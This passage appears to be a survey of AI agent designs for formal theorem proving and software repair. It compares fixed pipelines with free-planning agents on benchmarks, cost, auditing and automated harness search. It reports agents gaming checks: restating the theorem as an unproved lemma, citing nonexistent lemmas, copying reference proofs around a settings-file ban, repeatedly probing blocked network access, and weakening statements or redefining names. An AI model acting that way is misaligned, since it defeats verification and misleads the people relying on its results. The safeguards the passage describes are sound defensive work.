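Plans made this way also have recurring faults. Tsoukalas and colleagues read the best attempts at problems the system had not solved and found that the agent often put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Telling it not to didn't help. In other attempts it relied on nonexistent lemmas that it described as known results. *Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar fault in a system that lets a mathematician redirect the agent during a run. In the paper's case study, a mathematician sent 28 messages and the agent launched 38 sub-agent runs. The only substantive correction concerned a sub-agent that had proved a trivial restatement of an earlier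 lemma instead of its target.

### How much planning structure the strongest systems use

Several systems from 2026 require a lemma graph. In *Goedel-Architect* (2026), a model writes a blueprint, provers try to prove all the open lemmas in parallel, and failures lead to a revision of the whole blueprint. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) divides the work between a planning agent, an agent that writes Lean, and agents that only answer yes-or-no questions about the others' output. *FormaTheoria* (2026) alternates between a proving agent and a decomposing agent. It stores the graph between runs because a long proof can need tens of thousands of lines of Lean, which won't fit into one run. In these systems, designers fixed the roles and the cycle, while the models decide which lemmas to try.

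Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Turing Agent*, add a check on the plan itself. Before any work starts on a set of smaller claims, the agent must prove in Lean that the claims together imply the larger one:

```
C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₙ   ⇒   P
```

This check rules out plans whose pieces don't together imply *P*. It doesn't establish that the pieces are true or easier to prove than *P*. A piece that merely restates *P* passes, because every statement implies itself, so the check doesn't prevent the evasion that Tsoukalas and colleagues found.

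Chen, Wang and colleagues tried their system, Turing Agent, on a collection of AI-written research results from OpenAI. Of the collection's 121 results in theoretical computer science, 22 had no complete Lean proof. Running on open-weight DeepSeek models, Turing Agent completed the proofs of three of these, one of which took about a hundred auxiliary claims.

It also proved claims that its final proofs never used. The waste can be large. The MerLean system spent eighteen days on an open conjecture about graphs, pursuing several proof strategies in parallel over 694 lemmas. According to *Maximizing Algebraic Connectivity with 2(n-2) Edges* (2026), it wrote about 240,000 lines of Lean, and the published proof needed 29,938 of them, about one in eight.

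Whether the compulsory graph improves results is doubtful. The main comparisons so far are these:

- **PutnamBench**, a set of 672 Putnam problems. Goedel-Architect solved 597 with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using informal proofs as a starting point and up to four runs per problem. Moalla and colleagues' plain loop solved 598 with the same model in one long run each, for an estimated $1.08 per problem against $1.47.
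- **FormalQualBench**, 23 theorems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. With Claude Opus 4.7, MerLean solved ten and the plain loop nine. MerLean's cost per solved problem was $118, against $44.
- **The nine Erdős problems.** The full AlphaProof Nexus system keeps a shared pool of proof attempts, which other models rank. A basic version, with no pool and no AlphaProof, also solved all nine. The full system was two to five times cheaper on two of the problems, including 125, and about half as cost-efficient on most of the others.
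- **Open conjectures about integer sequences.** *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that sub-agents, persistent memory, a to-do list and a store of 476,000 papers made no difference to accuracy on these, compared with a basic ReAct agent with minimal tools.

The Erdős comparison is biased towards the full system because Tsoukalas and colleagues chose nine problems that the system had solved. Even so, problem 125 seems to support using more structure, since Moalla and colleagues' loop failed on it in all sixteen attempts, each time because Lean timed out.

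The plain loop still depends on design choices. Moalla and colleagues fixed the points at which it resets its history, and although the model can submit a proof at any time, the loop ends only when a proof is accepted or the money runs out. When they removed library search and the other tools for looking things up and testing fragments, the number of Putnam problems solved fell from 69 to 49 out of 100. Restoring any one of these tools recovered most of the loss, so having some way to check things mattered more than having many tools to choose from. Simple loops have also only recently performed this well. Tsoukalas and colleagues built the elaborate version first because, when they planned the work, simple loops did poorly even on competition problems. They credit newer models for much of the improvement.

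*Eureka* (2026), a free public service for Lean proofs, solved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems with the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Across its eight benchmarks, the first run proved 83.4% of the entries, and restarting from saved work raised this to 94.2%. On the 24 olympiad problems among them, the number proved rose from 5 to 22. Restarts also use more computing time, so not all of the gain comes from keeping the earlier work.

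### Teams of agents on open mathematical problems

Anthropic and OpenAI have each described how large groups of agents worked on famous problems, and the accounts differ in who did the planning.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an employee without mathematical training had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. This is the conjecture that certain zeros of a function, which bear on the distribution of prime numbers, all lie on one line. Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. The employee, whose messages were mostly encouragement, asked it to try again, and Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 sub-agents. They ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's arguments. Once they had a result, sub-agents looked for counterexamples, searched 54 papers to see whether it was already known, and proved it again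 from scratch.

Claude did not prove the hypothesis this time, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Most of the tools here were Python scripts, and Claude wrote the Lean proof with another employee. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the hypothesis itself. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers.

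For the Navier–Stokes problem, people made the top-level decisions. The question is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the work went:

1. Staff gave separate groups of agents different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.
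2. Nearly 100 agents worked on an easier question, about fluids without friction, and settled it in about 50 hours.
3. Staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from other famous problems and gave them the new result.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

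Eighty-eight hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents that had received such a digest of ideas proved that the flow can break down. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. Lean therefore verified the argument after it was finished, whereas Numina-Lean-Agent uses Lean throughout.

The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, an average of 13 million tokens and 270 messages for each of the 10,000 agents. Claude's whole effort on the zeros took 31 million tokens. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimates that the computation cost several million dollars. The article also reports OpenAI's dispute over credit with Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on closely related problems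 with AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw their work.

OpenAI describes how staff divided the work between groups, but not how the 10,000 agents divided it among themselves. Neither company reports a test in which the same model used the same number of tokens without dividing the work, so outsiders can't tell how much the teamwork added.

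## When does a fixed order still win?

Designers who fix the order in advance hope for predictable costs, repeatable behaviour, easy auditing, and a system that weaker models can run. Software repair is a good place to test these claims because researchers have tried both designs on the same tasks since 2024.

Most of them use SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports, called issues, from 12 open-source Python projects. A system receives an issue and the project's code and has to produce a patch, which is a set of code changes. The patch counts as correct only if it passes tests that the system never sees. SWE-bench Lite contains 300 of these issues, and SWE-bench Verified contains 500 that engineers checked by hand.

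### Three fixed stages against the agents of 2024

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether software repair needed agents at all. Their system always goes through the same three stages:

1. **Localisation.** The model reads a tree of the project's file names and lists suspicious files, and a similarity search adds more. The model then reads only the headers of the classes and functions in those files, picks some of them, and finally picks the places to edit.
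2. **Repair.** The model draws four sets of edit locations and writes ten patches for each, 40 in all.
3. **Validation.** The model writes tests meant to reproduce the reported fault. The system filters the patches with these tests and the project's existing ones, then submits the most common survivor.

With GPT-4o, Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, or 32%. The best open-source agent, AutoCodeRover-v2, fixed 92 with the same model. Eight closed commercial tools did better. The best fixed 43% of the issues, and one of the eight was built on Agentless.

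The fixed order's lead of four issues shows that the agents' extra freedom had gained them little, though not that the fixed order was better. Xia and colleagues attribute this to weaknesses in the models of the time. An agent might take 30 or 40 turns, each depending on the ones before, and the models were bad at discounting misleading results, so one early mistake could spoil everything after it.

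Much of Agentless's score came from choosing well among many patches. A majority vote over 40 patches per issue fixed 77 issues. Filtering with the existing tests raised this to 81, and adding the reproduction tests raised it to 96. Always choosing a correct patch when there was one would have fixed 126.

The localisation stage shows the drawback of a fixed order. In 82% of cases, the list of suspicious files included everything the developers' fix changed. This fell to 58% after the model narrowed the list to classes and functions, and each of the four final sets of edit locations was complete only about 49% of the time. A bug can sometimes be fixed in a different place, so an incomplete list did not always prevent a fix. But a later stage cannot open a file that the first stage missed, whereas an agent can.

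### What later agents achieved

In *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a team led by Moonshot AI trained a 72-billion-parameter model for the same kind of workflow. One role writes 40 patches and another writes 40 tests. The system scores each patch on all the generated tests that fail on the original code:

```
score =  faults the patch fixes / tests that failed before
       + tests that still pass / tests that passed before
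```

Suppose the test files contain ten failing tests and 200 passing ones. A patch that fixes eight and breaks nothing scores 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. A patch that fixes nine but breaks 40 scores 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, so the system submits the first.

This workflow fixed 60.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, the best result for any fixed workflow at the time. With only one patch and one test, it fixed 48.0%. The team then trained the same model to work as an agent, using 5,000 recorded agent runs, and it fixed 48.6% in a single attempt. The two designs were therefore nearly equal with one attempt each. The workflow's 12-point lead came from making 40 attempts and choosing among them, and an agent could also make 40 attempts.

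By then other agents had overtaken Agentless. *SGAgent* (2026) describes agents that locate a fault, suggest a repair and then write it. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet they fixed 51.3% of SWE-bench Lite, more than a later version of Agentless using the same model. But Martinez and Franch (2025), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, examined 80 approaches, from single models without agents to teams of agents, and found that no one architecture consistently scored best.

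The 2026 results come from much simpler agents. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports a September score of 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 and scores above 96% for two other models. All three ran in mini-SWE-agent, which SWE-bench describes as a simple agent loop with a command line and no special structure.

These scores are too high to take at face value. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82, had material flaws in the tests or the description. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. Claude Opus 5's score of 97% leaves only 15 failures, so it passed at least 67 of those 82 problems. Memorization is the most likely reason, since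 OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are also broken.

The 2024 ranking therefore no longer holds, but the new one gives little evidence about control flow. Vals AI ran its three leading models in the same loop, so we can't tell from its scores how those models would do with Agentless's three stages. The improvement since 2024 combines the effects of better models, memorized solutions and whatever the agent loop adds.

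### Predictable cost

A designer who fixes the steps can also price them. Xia and colleagues' figures for Agentless break down like this:

| Step | Average cost per issue |
|---|---|
| Find files | $0.06 |
| Find classes and functions | $0.02 |
| Find edit locations | $0.07 |
| Write 40 patches | $0.29 |
| Run existing tests | $0.01 |
| Write and run reproduction tests | $0.25 |
| Total | $0.70 |

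An agent's cost depends on how each run goes. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) used a Lean-proving agent with Claude Opus 5 to solve all 672 PutnamBench problems. The proving agent's median cost was $2.49 per problem, but the most expensive problem cost $34.01, almost 14 times as much.

Loops with loose limits can waste much more. On 100 proofs about software, Lwin ran Numina-Lean-Agent, which doesn't limit how often the agent compiles, with Claude Fable 5. It solved 86 for $2,011, while Claude Code without special tools solved 96 with the same model for $157. The two runs had different limits on attempts, so the loop may not explain the whole gap.

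A predictable cost isn't always a low one. Dividing the cost per issue by the share of issues fixed gives the cost of each success:

| System | Model | Fixed | Cost per issue | Cost per fixed issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 32.0% | $0.70 | $2.19 |
| Moatless, an agent | GPT-4o | 24.7% | $0.14 | $0.57 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | $1.62 | $7.04 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | $1.29 | $1.33 |

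The first three rows are for SWE-bench Lite in 2024 and the last is for SWE-bench Verified in 2026, so only the first three are directly comparable. Even among those, one agent fixed issues for about a quarter of what Agentless spent.

Designers can also cap an agent's spending. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a Lean agent that can start sub-agents, which can start their own. Its hardest proofs used more than 300 sub-agents. With each attempt stopped after 30 minutes, EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 difficult statements about programs. A cap like this limits spending but leaves some proofs unfinished. For anyone with hundreds of problems, the average cost per problem matters more than the spread. Lwin's run cost $3,169 in total, including a second model that reviewed each proof.

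The amount of computation can also vary when the order is fixed. AlphaGeometry's loop stops after one run of the symbolic engine on an easy theorem, but on a hard one it can keep searching until it reaches its limit on rounds.

### Repeatable behaviour

*Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) lists reproducibility as one of the aims of workflow-based designs. A fixed order repeats the same sequence of steps, but the outputs can still differ because each call to the model usually involves random sampling. Yang and colleagues' workflow relies on this sampling, drawing 39 of its 40 patches with extra randomness to get varied candidates.

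SPL, a language that Gong presented in July 2026, makes the boundary between the random and the repeatable steps explicit. The programmer marks every step with the component that carries it out. GENERATE calls a language model and EVALUATE asks it for a judgement, while SOLVE sends an expression to a solver and ASSERT stops the work unless a check succeeds. A short program to differentiate a function might look like this:

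```
GENERATE translate(@problem) INTO @f
SOLVE @d SYMPY := "diff({@f}, x)"
ASSERT simplify({@d} - diff({@f}, x)) == 0
    OTHERWISE RETURN @d WITH status = 'failed'
GENERATE explain(@d) INTO @answer
```

The model turns the problem into a formula, the algebra program SymPy differentiates it, and the model explains the result. The programmer writes every possible path, but the model can choose among them. EVALUATE can decide a branch, and a loop can continue until the model judges the work complete, for at most five rounds by default. SPL therefore allows a little run-time planning within an order the programmer wrote.

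Gong tested SPL on 20 mathematics problems with ten models. In the solver version, each model broke the problem into steps for a solver to carry out, and a run passed if every step executed. Over three runs per problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 85% of the time, the same as in an earlier single run. Microsoft's phi4 fell from 85% to 67%, although neither the order nor the solver had changed. Part of that drop may be noise, because with 20 problems, each problem accounts for five percentage points of a single run's pass rate.

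Gong also describes a stricter design, Compiled AI, which calls the model once to write an ordinary program and never calls it again. The program's behaviour is fully repeatable, but it can't adapt to anything its author didn't foresee. Measurements of how much agents vary are scarce. Lwin ran each configuration once and warns that the results give no estimate of variance.

### Weaker models

A small model can follow a few fixed steps more easily than it can plan. In Gong's test, gemma4:e2b got the best solver score, 93%. It is a Google model with about two billion parameters that runs on a local machine. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 is within the margin of error, but matching a much larger model is a good result for a fixed order.

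The score counts a run as a pass if the solver can execute the steps, though, even if they are the wrong steps. Suppose the problem is to differentiate x⁴ − 2x² + 1 and the model writes x⁴ − 2x + 1 in the first line of the program above. SymPy returns 4x³ − 2, when the right answer is 4x³ − 4x. The ASSERT line then differentiates the same wrong formula, finds no difference and accepts the answer. Gong's examples use this kind of check. The comparison with models working alone is even less informative about correctness, because any non-empty response from those models counted as a pass.

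Not all small models benefit, either. Phi3 passed only 32% of its solver runs, and smaller models in earlier tests could choose a solver but could not write in its language. Some failures like these have trivial causes. In a preliminary run, phi4 scored 0% because it wrapped its plans in formatting marks that the solver rejected. A few lines of code that removed the marks fixed the problem.

Fixed stages also make a model easier to train. Yang and colleagues point out that each stage produces a single answer that can be checked, while reinforcement learning on agents often becomes unstable when runs last dozens of steps. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) kept Agentless's three stages for this reason and simplified the first so that training could focus on writing patches. Kimi-Dev became an agent after training on 5,000 recorded runs, which suggests that skills learned in fixed stages carry over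 to agent work.

The range of models that need such help is shrinking. According to Lwin's comparison table, a plain command-line agent from NEAR AI solved all 672 PutnamBench problems using DeepSeek V4 and retries, at an average of $0.17 each. Most systems that use the strongest proprietary models cost far more.

### Auditing

When a fixed pipeline fails, its designers can see which stage failed. Xia and colleagues could count how often their file search missed the right file. In SPL, each failed run ends with a status code, so Gong could tell that 26 of the 60 solver runs by the model lfm2.5 failed because the plan was malformed, before it reached any solver. With an agent, the mistake may be anywhere in a long history and may look reasonable by itself.

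Yang and colleagues make the opposite complaint about fixed workflows. Each stage is one call with very long reasoning, so if the model goes wrong, the evidence is somewhere inside that text. An agent at least records each action and its result.

The stronger argument for a fixed order is that the model can do less. Lwin's agents had access to files and a command line, and in early runs some of them found the benchmark's reference proofs, on the same machine or online, and submitted nearly identical ones. A settings file listing forbidden locations didn't stop them, so Lwin had to restrict file and network access through the operating system. In a later run, Numina-Lean-Agent tried to reach public code-hosting sites 425 times, across 26 of 86 tasks, and the sandbox blocked every request. A model that only answers prompts in Agentless's three stages can't make such requests.

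Agents also create simpler bookkeeping problems. In 5 of 97 cases, the proof stored on disk differed from the one the agent had submitted. Lwin's system now computes a digest, a short fingerprint of a file's exact contents, and accepts a proof only if the digests from the checker, the reviewer and the stored file match. For proofs, this is enough for many purposes, because a reader who can check a proof has less need to reconstruct how the agent reached it.

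### A free planner with a narrow specialist

*AIProver*, from October 2026, combines the two designs to translate theorems and proofs from ordinary mathematical English into Lean. The specialist is Leanstral-1.5, Mistral's open-weight model with 119 billion parameters, which the researchers trained further on this task. It can work alone or as a sub-agent, writing the Lean and searching for proofs while a general coding agent plans and splits up the work.

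The test set has 771 theorems, most of them from research papers with no Lean version online. A system gets four attempts at each, and an attempt succeeds only if Lean accepts a complete proof and two judge models both mark it as stating the right theorem. The specialist alone solved 36.7%, at $0.32 per attempt. The table gives results for the general agents, with costs per attempt where the paper reports them.

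| General agent | Alone | With OpenGauss | With Numina-Lean-Agent | With AIProver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 5) | 41.9% | 54.3%, $1.80 | 72.5%, $2.03 | 79.8%, $1.55 |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 34.1% | 41.9%, $1.05 | 44.5%, $1.08 | 62.4%, $0.85 |

A router that sent each theorem to either Claude Code or the specialist could not have done this well. Of the 471 theorems in logic and the foundations of mathematics, Claude Code alone solved 157 and the specialist alone solved 116, which makes at most 273 different theorems. Together they solved 333, including at least 60 that neither had solved alone. Some of these may be luck, since both systems vary between attempts, but 60 is a lot. The most natural explanation is that Claude Code split the hard theorems into pieces the specialist could handle.

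On those same theorems, though, Numina-Lean-Agent's tools did almost as well as the specialist (70.1% against 70.7%). The specialist's lead comes from algebra and number theory.

The specialist has a fixed job but not a fixed sequence of steps, because inside its harness it still reasons, calls Lean and reacts to the results. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of free planning, because the pair had two models instead of one and the researchers didn't test a version in which Claude Code wrote one plan and the specialist then followed it in a set order. The results do support giving narrow, checkable work to a component built for it.

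*TDFlow* (2025) reverses the arrangement for software repair. People fix the order of the stages, as in Agentless, but each stage is a sub-agent with its own tools. This keeps the overall path predictable while letting each sub-agent adapt somewhat within its stage.

### Who controls the statement

A proof checker, like a solver, guarantees only the statement it was given. Claude Code with Opus 5 produced Lean files that compiled for 92.2% of AIProver's test theorems, but the judges accepted the statement for only 41.9%. The paper also cites a benchmark on which the best agent's statements compiled 61.8% of the time and had the right meaning 11.2% of the time.

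An agent that can edit the whole file has several ways to prove something easier than the target, by accident or otherwise. It can drop a condition, or add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. It can also change what a word means. Lean's library defines the greatest element of a set roughly like this:

```
library:     IsGreatest S a  means  a is in S, and no member of S exceeds a
redefined:   IsGreatest S a  means  a is in S
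```

With the second definition, an agent can prove that 1 is the greatest element of {1, 2, 3}. The theorem's text hasn't changed, so comparing only the text won't reveal the problem.

Several systems from 2026 guard against this by comparing the result with a trusted original:

- **Freezing the statement.** EasyProver's agents can plan as they like, but they can change only the proof and not the theorem above it. A separate program, Lean Comparator, then checks the finished file and allows only a short list of standard axioms. An agent's own report of success counts for nothing. Under these rules EasyProver proved 669 of the 672 PutnamBench problems.
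- **Guarding the names.** Lwin's system compares the statement with the original and rejects any new definition that changes what a name in it refers to. A fresh copy of the model, which can't read the first one's reasoning, then looks for weakened statements and circular arguments. Lwin warns that a reviewer from the same model family may share its blind spots.
- **Proving equivalence.** While training its specialist, AIProver's software tries to prove that the new statement implies the trusted one and that the trusted one implies the new one. If only one direction works, the new statement is probably too weak or too strong. An unfinished proof of the right theorem earns a reward of 0.50, while a complete proof of an unrelated one earns 0.30.

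Any two true theorems imply each other, since a proof of either can ignore the assumption. The equivalence check is therefore informative only because it uses simple automated tactics, which usually can't prove a hard theorem without using the assumption. Because these tactics are weak, the check can also miss statements that really are equivalent.

All three safeguards need a trusted formal statement. *AIProver* reports that mathematicians supplied the target statements for Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If a statement exists only in English, a person or a model still has to judge whether the Lean version matches it, and AIProver's final test uses language models for that.

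Fixing the order doesn't remove this problem, since LLM+P and Logic-LM have a fixed order and still let the model write the formal statement. An agent given a formal statement it can't change is safer in this respect than a fixed pipeline whose model writes its own.

### Conditions that favour each design

| Condition | Design it favours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each problem must cost about the same | Fixed order | Agentless's steps have known prices, while the costliest proof in Lwin's run cost almost 14 times the median |
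| The model is small and the solver's input format is simple | Fixed order | A two-billion-parameter model completed 93% of Gong's solver runs |
| The model must not reach files or networks | Fixed order | Lwin's agents found reference proofs until the operating system blocked them |
| Early mistakes are common and need correcting | Run-time planning | Agentless's first stage missed a needed file in 18% of issues, and later stages could not recover it |
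| A strong model works towards a frozen, checkable statement | Run-time planning with a fixed final check | Ganguly and colleagues' agent proved 669 of 672 problems |
| A large job contains narrow work that a specialist can do | Free planner with a specialist | *AIProver* raised Claude Code from 41.9% to 79.8% |

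## Can the order be found by search or training instead of by hand?

Intuition is a poor guide to finding a good fixed order. *Addressing the Challenges of Planning Language Generation* (Kagitha, Zhu and Zhang, 2025) compared eight hand-designed pipelines in which a language model writes planning problems in PDDL. In LLM+P an expert wrote the domain file, but here Qwen3-32B wrote both the domain file and the problem file from an English description. A planner then searched for a plan, and a validator checked it against the correct files. Each domain had 100 problems.

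With a minimal prompt, the model got 7% of the problems right in Blocksworld and 57% in Logistics, a domain about delivering packages. Changing the design had these effects:

- An explanation of PDDL in the prompt raised Blocksworld to 23% but left Logistics at 54%.
- Extra stages, such as writing a summary before the PDDL, did nothing for Blocksworld and made Logistics worse.
- Having the model write Python, which a program then converted into PDDL, lowered the scores. The conversion failed more than half the time.
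- A grammar that allowed only valid PDDL removed every syntax error, but 98% of the files then had the wrong meaning. This test used an older model, Qwen2.5-32B.
- Revising the files after error messages up to doubled the Blocksworld score and raised the Logistics score by up to half.

Each figure comes from a single run, so the three-point drop in Logistics is too small to be meaningful, but the 16-point rise in Blocksworld is more than three times its standard error. The validator's messages also depend on the correct files, which a real user wouldn't have, although in Logistics the planner's messages alone worked as well. No design helped the smaller Qwen3-8B, which stayed near zero. For the larger model, a change that tripled the score in one domain did nothing in another, so designers have to test their ideas, and a program can do that testing for them.

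### Searching over workflows

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) sets out the general approach, now known as ADAS, which needs a space of possible designs, a method for exploring it and a way to score each design. In the paper, a design can be any Python program that calls a language model. GPT-4 wrote a program, ran it on sample problems and added it to an archive with its score. It then read the whole archive before writing the next program. After 30 rounds, the best program scored 79.4 on reading comprehension, against 65.8 for the best hand-designed agent. On maths problems in several languages it scored 53.4%, against 39.0%. The gains on science and general-knowledge questions were small enough to be noise.

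Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, replaced the archive with a tree. AFlow uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its effort on branches that have scored well but keeps trying others. Each point in the tree is a complete workflow written as code, and each branch is one edit. People supply some building blocks, such as a vote among several answers, a review step and a step that tests code. The search goes like this:

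1. **Set up.** Put 20% of the problems aside for the search. Run a blank workflow, a single call to the model, on them five times, and keep the problems whose results vary most.
2. **Select.** Pick a workflow to improve, either the blank one or one of the best so far.
3. **Expand.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the workflow, its wrong answers, and a record of which earlier edits to it helped. It then makes a change.
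4. **Evaluate.** Run the new workflow five times on the sample problems and average the scores.
5. **Record.** Store the edit and its effect with the parent workflow, then return to step 2. Stop after 20 rounds, or sooner if the best scores stop rising.

Step 2 picks workflow *i*, with score *s_i*, from *n* candidates with this probability:

```
P(i) = 0.2 · (1/n)  +  0.8 · exp(0.4·(s_i − s_max)) / Σ_j exp(0.4·(s_j − s_max))
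```

Suppose two workflows score 80 and 75 and the blank one scores 60, with scores entered in percentage points. Their selection probabilities are 77%, 16% and 7%. The first term ensures that the blank workflow can still be selected, so the search can start over if its edits don't improve the score.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the search added a building block in each of rounds 2 and 3 and improved a prompt in rounds 8 and 10. In round 5 it added a reviewer that changed answers without reasoning about them, and accuracy fell. The table gives test scores with GPT-4o-mini. MBPP contains short programming tasks, and MATH contains competition maths problems.

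| | MBPP | MATH | GSM8K | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call to the model | 71.8 | 48.6 | 92.7 | 72.8 |
| Vote over five answers | 73.6 | 50.4 | 92.7 | 76.0 |
| ADAS | 53.4 | 35.4 | 90.8 | 67.2 |
| AFlow | 83.4 | 56.2 | 93.5 | 80.3 |

AFlow beat the vote, the best hand-designed method on average, by 4.3 points. Its largest gain over hand-designed methods was on MBPP, where it found a workflow that writes tests and runs them, much as AlphaCodium does. People had included a testing step among the blocks they supplied, which made this workflow easier to find.

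### What a search costs

*Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that one AFlow search costs about $44 with the recommended settings. In *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* (2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues measured token use of between one million and 100 million, mostly from running candidates on the sample problems. Scores levelled off early, and the five best workflows scored nearly the same.

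They therefore had the model predict each workflow's score, and corrected the prediction by running the workflow on only 1% to 3% of the sample problems. This cut token use by up to 83% and lowered performance by 0.61% on average. The predictions correlated only moderately with the true scores (0.52), but that was apparently enough, because choosing the wrong one of several similar workflows does little harm.

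A found workflow also has to pay for itself. Let *C* be the cost of the search, let *c* and *a* be the old design's cost and accuracy per question, and let *c′* and *a′* be the new design's. Over *n* questions, the cost of each correct answer is:

```
old design:  c / a
new design:  (C/n + c′) / a′
```

The new design is cheaper once *n* exceeds *C* / (*c*·*a′*/*a* − *c′*). If it is right 10% more often but costs 10% more to run, the denominator is zero and the new design never becomes cheaper. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, applied this kind of test to ADAS-style searches on four datasets. On two of them the search paid off after about 15,000 questions, and on the other two it never did. The measure suits tasks where a wrong answer wastes only the money spent on the attempt. Where mistakes do further harm, it may be reasonable to pay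 more for a more accurate design.

El and colleagues also found that designers produced worse programs when they read the whole archive, as in ADAS, than when they ignored it. The programs averaged 52.2% on test questions with the archive, compared with 55.9% when GPT-4-style designers started from the same seven hand-written agents every time.

### Searching over whole harnesses

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) widened the search from workflows to the whole harness, meaning everything around the model, and used Claude Code to run it. In each round, Claude Code looks through a folder containing the code, scores and full logs of every earlier harness, decides why runs failed and writes new candidates. A typical search tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours. In a text-classification test, the median candidate scored 50.0% when Claude Code had the full logs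 and 34.9% when it got summaries instead.

The search uses free planning, since the agent chooses what to read and what to change, but it produces an ordinary program that stays the same from one problem to the next.

Lee and colleagues searched for a better harness for Claude Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The best one they found scored 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for one of the two hand-built harnesses the search started from and 81.8% for the best hand-built harness on the leaderboard. The 1.7-point gain is only about one and a half tasks, and they measured it on the same tasks they used for the search. *HarnessFlow* (2026) avoids this overlap by choosing a harness on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

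A search also runs the model many times, and the same computation could go into extra attempts at each task. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared the two uses on a corrected version of the benchmark, allowing five rounds for each method. The scores are averages over three models:

| Method | Without tests to check answers | With tests, pass@5 |
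|---|---|---|
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Revising the answer five times | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One harness evolved for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness revised separately for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

A single attempt with the starting harness scored 68.2 in the run without tests, so evolving a shared harness gained nothing there. Evolving a harness on 45 tasks also left the average on 34 other tasks unchanged at 63.2%. This is strong evidence against one search method on one benchmark. The starting harness had only a command line, which is enough for most of the tasks that these models can solve, so a better harness had little room to help.

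Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, asked whether a better harness solves new problems or solves the same ones more reliably. On LawBench, where the task is to predict criminal charges, a harness found by search let GPT-OSS-20B beat GPT-OSS-120B by 16 points with one attempt, but the smaller model trailed by four points with 64 attempts. Most of the gain came from solving tasks more reliably that the small model could already solve occasionally. With the new harness, it solved 49 of the 53 tasks it had solved at least once with the old one, plus seven others.

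The harness can do more when it controls what the model gets to read. One question in Kim and colleagues' tests depended on the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The old harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the producer's article in 128 attempts. The new one searched for the name from the first search, found the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. On the hard questions in that set, though, the new harnesses solved at most 73% within 128 attempts. The old harness solved 71%, or 78% with a larger model.

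### Moving a found design to other tasks and models

A design found by search is more useful if it works beyond the tasks and model that shaped it. *HarnessCompass* (2026) and *AutoSaddler* (2026) tested harnesses on a model that the search had not used, and several of the studies above ran similar tests:

| Study | Found with | Moved to | Score to beat | Found design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Maths problems | Reading comprehension | 65.8 | 71.9 |
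| Lee and colleagues | Three text-classification sets | Nine other sets | 70.2 | 73.1 |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | 45 command-line tasks | 34 others | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Zhang, Xiang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V2.5 | GPT-4o-mini | 91.6 | 90.8 |
| *HarnessCompass* | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0 | 73.8 |
| *AutoSaddler* | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 35.6 |

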